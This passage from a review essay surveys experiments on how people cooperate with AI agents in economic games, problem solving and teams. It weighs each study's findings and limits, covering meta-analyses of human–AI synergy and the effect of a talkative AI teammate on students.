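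Mutzner and colleagues tested for a similar spillover by having participants make a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group after the public goods game. The earlier label made no significant difference to that choice. With one choice from each of 236 people, the test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the second spillover experiment.

### When other people may be using AI

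A machine may affect cooperation even when it is not a player. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had groups of four play a public goods game once, with 20 tokens each. They compared two conditions in which participants could not use AI. In one, the ban applied to everyone, while in the other, participants learned that some group members might be using AI to help them decide.

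Participants contributed an average of 9.53 tokens under the general ban and 7.39, about 22% less, when others might be using AI. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. The researchers had expected lower contributions, because people might assume that AI recommends selfish choices. That assumption would be right for some models. When the researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

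They had also predicted that possible AI use would help in a coordination game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's return. Instead, average effort fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours out of 20. Concern that AI would give selfish advice does not easily explain this, because a selfish player also gains from matching the others' effort.

These results are tentative. Each condition had only about 80 people, and the P value for contributions was 0.042. The researchers used one-sided tests for their predictions, and a two-sided test would probably have given a P value above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the second condition, participants also faced a ban that did not apply to everyone, and some may have contributed less because this seemed unfair.

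The finding is still relevant to the proposal to let bots hide that they are bots, because it suggests that uncertainty about machines can reduce cooperation. However, Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) that suggests otherwise. In that experiment, AI made decisions for one of the players, and cooperation fell when participants knew this but not when they were unsure whether they faced a human or an AI.

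### Communication with a machine partner

Incentives can reduce the gap between people's cooperation with humans and with machines. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues in which punishment alone raised cooperation with supposed machines but did not close the gap, while punishment combined with rewards did.

Communication may also help people and bots cooperate. Crandall and colleagues let S++ send and respond to simple messages about its plans. Without messages, neither human pairs nor human–bot pairs cooperated often. In both kinds of pair, messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated. The bot also usually did what it said it would, while many people did not. But the experiment hid each partner's identity, so it could not show whether messages help once people know that a machine sent them.

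In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested this with 234 people, who were told they were playing with a language-model agent, GPT-5.2. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. One conversation was probably enough because the agent opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, which left little to renegotiate.

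When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the agent than with another person. This difference was of borderline statistical significance, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore found no sign of a machine penalty when people could talk. But it had no human pairs without chat, so it cannot show whether there was a penalty without chat that communication removed.

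The location of the sessions also complicates the comparisons. The researchers used a laboratory in Lancaster for the two conditions in which people chatted with the agent, and one in Birmingham for the other two. They expected no effect because both laboratories recruit similar students under the same procedures. A difference between the student groups could more easily explain the 8-point gap than the 35-point rise with chat.

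People also seem to have used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which the researchers estimated 40% of participants used. With the agent, tit-for-tat was absent, and the most common strategy, also at an estimated 40%, was to cooperate whatever the partner did. These estimates are uncertain because the agent rarely defected, which makes it hard to distinguish participants who would have punished a defection from those who would have forgiven it.

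## AI agents in problem solving and teamwork

An AI agent can also bring ideas to a group, for instance by finding a solution that its members would probably have missed. The benefit continues after the agent is removed only if people can learn the solution and pass it on.

### Passing on a machine's discovery

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026). The researchers included Rahwan, whose 2019 article named co-behaviour.

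Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The links worth 400 lay behind early losses, so players who avoided those losses never reached them. In an invented example, three losses of 50 followed by seven gains of 400 total 2,650 points, while ten safe moves worth 100 each total 1,000. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few players to find the better strategy. They also trained a program that learns by trial and error which moves lead to higher scores later. In five minutes it practised on 1,000 networks and found the strategy, while people had time for six networks.

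The researchers then set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations were entirely human. In the other half, trained programs took three of the eight places in the first generation, and all players in later generations were human.

From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on a network, copied them and then tried the network themselves. After four such lessons, they solved new networks, and the next generation could learn from those moves. The networks kept changing, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route. Players knew that some of the demonstrators might be machines but not which ones, so the machine penalty could have little effect on their choice.

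Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines. The strategy survived in every later generation in nine of these populations and died out in the other six. People in the mixed populations outscored those in the human-only populations by about 405 points in the generation after the machines and by 229 points in the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of people in the mixed populations described the strategy in their own words, although they knew nobody in the next generation would read the description. This suggests many understood the strategy and were not just copying moves.

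Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts among people when it is hard for them to find, possible for them to learn and visibly better than what they already do. They contrast Go, where people have improved by studying a machine's play, with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins but has not given scientists a new intuition for predicting them.

The experiment met all three conditions at once, so it shows that a discovery can survive when they hold, but not that each is necessary. The evidence on what happens without them comes from simulations in the preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025). In these simulations, machines made no lasting difference when learners copied a random member of the previous generation instead of the best one. The benefit was also limited to strategies that people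 rarely found alone and that were moderately hard to pass on.

Participants saw accurate scores, which made the third condition easy to meet, and about 87% chose the highest-scoring demonstrator available. Outside a laboratory, people seldom see such scores, and a strategy that starts with losses may look like a mistake to anyone who sees only the start.

The comparison also does not show that machines are better teachers than people, because the mixed populations began with three expert players and the human-only ones with none. A person who had practised on 1,000 networks might have spread the strategy just as well, as the one human discoverer began to do. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), Eisenmann suggests that machine discoveries can help people build new skills if people can understand them. The strategy here,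 accepting small losses early to reach large gains later, was unusually easy to understand because it fits into a single sentence.

### Searching for a word together

In that experiment, the machines influenced people but did not learn from them. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which people and machines could influence each other. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess, they received a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word's, measured with a language model that represents words as lists of numbers. The exact word scored about 202, but players did not know the maximum.

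Each game had ten rounds. One player made ten guesses in a round, and the next player saw the best guess so far. In mixed games, the software assigned each round at random to a person or to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from June 2025. People did not know that some guesses might come from AI. The mixed games involved 114 people, and 210 others played in all-human chains. Li and colleagues ran about 200 games of each kind and averaged the best scores across all rounds:

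| Who played | Average best score | Share of guesses in a game that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.76 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.83 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.25 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.08 | 0.29 |

The mixed groups also scored significantly higher than the all-human chains, which caught up by the ninth and tenth rounds. Adding Gemini therefore helped groups get close to the word sooner but did not clearly improve how close they were by the end.

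Pairing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced about a third of the improvement that came from pairing it with people (7.6 points compared with 22.5). Li and colleagues attribute this part to having two different agents. The rest seems to depend on people's habit, which the models lacked, of trying something unrelated after a poor hint and staying close to a good one. In Gemini-only games, the agents stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. Adding GPT-5.1 did not widen the search, as the share of unique guesses stayed at 0.37.

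Making Gemini's output more random did not help either. Random moves had helped in the colour game, where players had only three colours to choose from. The vocabulary in this game had more than 660,000 words, so a random change was unlikely to land near the target.

People and Gemini both behaved differently in mixed games, but Gemini changed much more. It scored higher and used more varied words than in games without people. People also used more varied words than in all-human chains but scored about the same. The mixed groups' lead over all-human chains must therefore have come mainly from Gemini's rounds.

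Li and colleagues call this mutual adaptation, although they write that people changed little. "Adaptation" may also overstate the change in the AI, because the model itself stayed the same. Gemini may have done better only because people gave it better starting words. Newer models may search more widely than these two, which would shrink the advantage of including people.

### Better than the human, or better than both

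Li and colleagues could compare mixed groups with both people alone and AI alone. Many studies make only the first comparison, so they can't show whether the AI would have done better by itself. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, an AI system 85, and the doctor with the system's advice 80. The advice helped the doctor, but the system did better alone. Researchers call an improvement over the human alone "augmentation". Human–AI "synergy" requires the pair to beat the better of the two, which here means getting more than 85 cases right.

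In a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared human–AI combinations with humans alone, and with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. They measured the gaps in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone. They beat the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and fell short of it where the AI outperformed people.

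The second comparison is demanding because, when a person and an AI system are equally good, chance will make one of them score higher in any given experiment, and the pair must beat that higher score. Even so, a negative average means that many people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice.

Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated it in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The gain over humans alone was 0.53, while synergy was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval includes the 2024 estimate, so synergy has not clearly worsened, but it remains negative.

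Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and those studies may be unusual. The researchers also checked the agents' work on a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Synergy tended to be higher when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have been the cause.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

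In a reanalysis announced by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development on 15 October 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2024 conclusion was too pessimistic. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, keeps the original 74 studies and their 370 results, and adds information about whether participants had been able to learn when to trust the AI.

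The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants in any condition which answers were right. Without this feedback, people have little way to discover that the AI is reliable on, for example, clear images but not blurred ones.

Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for studies with and without feedback, and for the subset in which the AI explained its advice:

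| Conditions | Number of results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy. One plausible reason is that an explanation makes bad advice more persuasive to someone who cannot check it. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but it is based on 24 results and its interval includes zero. There is stronger evidence that feedback makes a difference when the AI explains itself than that explanations and feedback together produce synergy.

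None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so those that offered it may also have used easier tasks or weaker AI. Berger and colleagues added the factors from the 2024 analysis to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They stress, however, that only experiments can establish the cause. They also note that most studies average over all trials, which hides improvement and could make their own estimate too low.

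In three studies with data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals about its accuracy. Following the AI would bring a human–AI pair's score closer to the AI's own. To beat the AI's score, people must also recognise when the AI is wrong and they are right.

The reanalysis gives good reason not to treat the 2024 average as a limit on what people and AI can do together. But it does not show that typical pairs achieve synergy, and it leaves the question open for chatbots. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, one of its authors, points out that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so cannot serve as independent feedback. A person who asks a chatbot to check its own advice may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

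### Two studies of teams

These meta-analyses measure how well people perform but not how they treat their colleagues. Two experiments with teams, in very different settings, show why both matter.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a working day developing solutions to real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had a commercial specialist and someone from research and development.

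Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. AEI's *The Surprising Benefits of Cooperative AI* cites an earlier analysis of 776 participants, in which solution quality was 0.37 standard deviations higher for individuals with AI, and 0.39 higher for teams with AI, than for individuals without AI. Adding a colleague therefore made little difference to average quality once a person had AI.

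AI also narrowed the gap between professions. Without it, researchers proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff more commercial ones, while people with AI proposed a more balanced mix whatever their background. The gains came mostly from better initial ideas, and AI did less to help people choose among them. The experiment had no AI-only condition, so it shows augmentation (people did better with AI than without it) but cannot test for synergy (people with AI doing better than either alone).

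Participants with AI also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. These reports do not measure whether colleagues listened to each other, and a person may enjoy the work more while relying less on the human partner.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, looked at how team members treated each other. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Students had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen teams had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI agent with the persona of a fellow team member.

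The agent was the most talkative member of all 16 teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students'. Students in these teams built less on their teammates' messages than students in all-human teams did (mean score 0.065 against 0.098), and their own messages had less influence (0.068 against 0.099). They also felt that influence was less equal within the team and reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though this last difference was only borderline significant.

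| | Procter & Gamble | Irvine |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 791 professionals | Students in 33 teams |
| Role of the AI | A tool for individuals and pairs | A third member in the chat |
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Effect on output | Better solutions | Not the focus; the dilemma had no correct answer |
| Effect on people | More positive emotions | Less response to teammates, lower sense of status |

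The two results are compatible because AI could improve a team's work while weakening the ties between its members, much as automatic steering raised drivers' earnings but ended turn-taking. However, neither experiment found both effects in the same team.

In the Irvine comparison, the teams with AI also had one student fewer, so the agent's effect cannot be fully separated from that of the number of students. Having only one human teammate to respond to and be heard by could have reduced participation. But with fewer students, each should also have had more room to talk, so the number of students is unlikely to explain all of the lower participation. A dominant human might have had the same effect as the agent. Within the AI teams, students felt less valued the more the agent talked (a correlation of −0.52), but with 16 teams the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8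 to almost zero. Teams of two students without AI, and teams with a deliberately talkative third student, would help separate these explanations.

The models used limit what either study can show about current AI. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might produce larger gains in quality or leave less for a human partner to add. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the lightest model in Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which may explain why the agent's messages contained so little new information. A more capable model might contribute more but also dominate a conversation more effectively, although designers can limit an agent's share of the messages.

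In a later experiment, reported in *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 student teams worked with an agent in weekly sessions. The agent used the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the software limited it to about 30% of the turns. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement, and in the other eight it encouraged quieter members to contribute.

Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one throughout. Teams with the supportive agent at first rated their teamwork lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher. A single session would have favoured the challenging agent on both measures. The change may not be due to time alone, because the researchers revised both agents after the first session and may have improved the supportive one more. The experiment also had no all-human teams, so it remains unclear whether the social drawback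 found in the 18-minute chats fades as people get used to an AI teammate.
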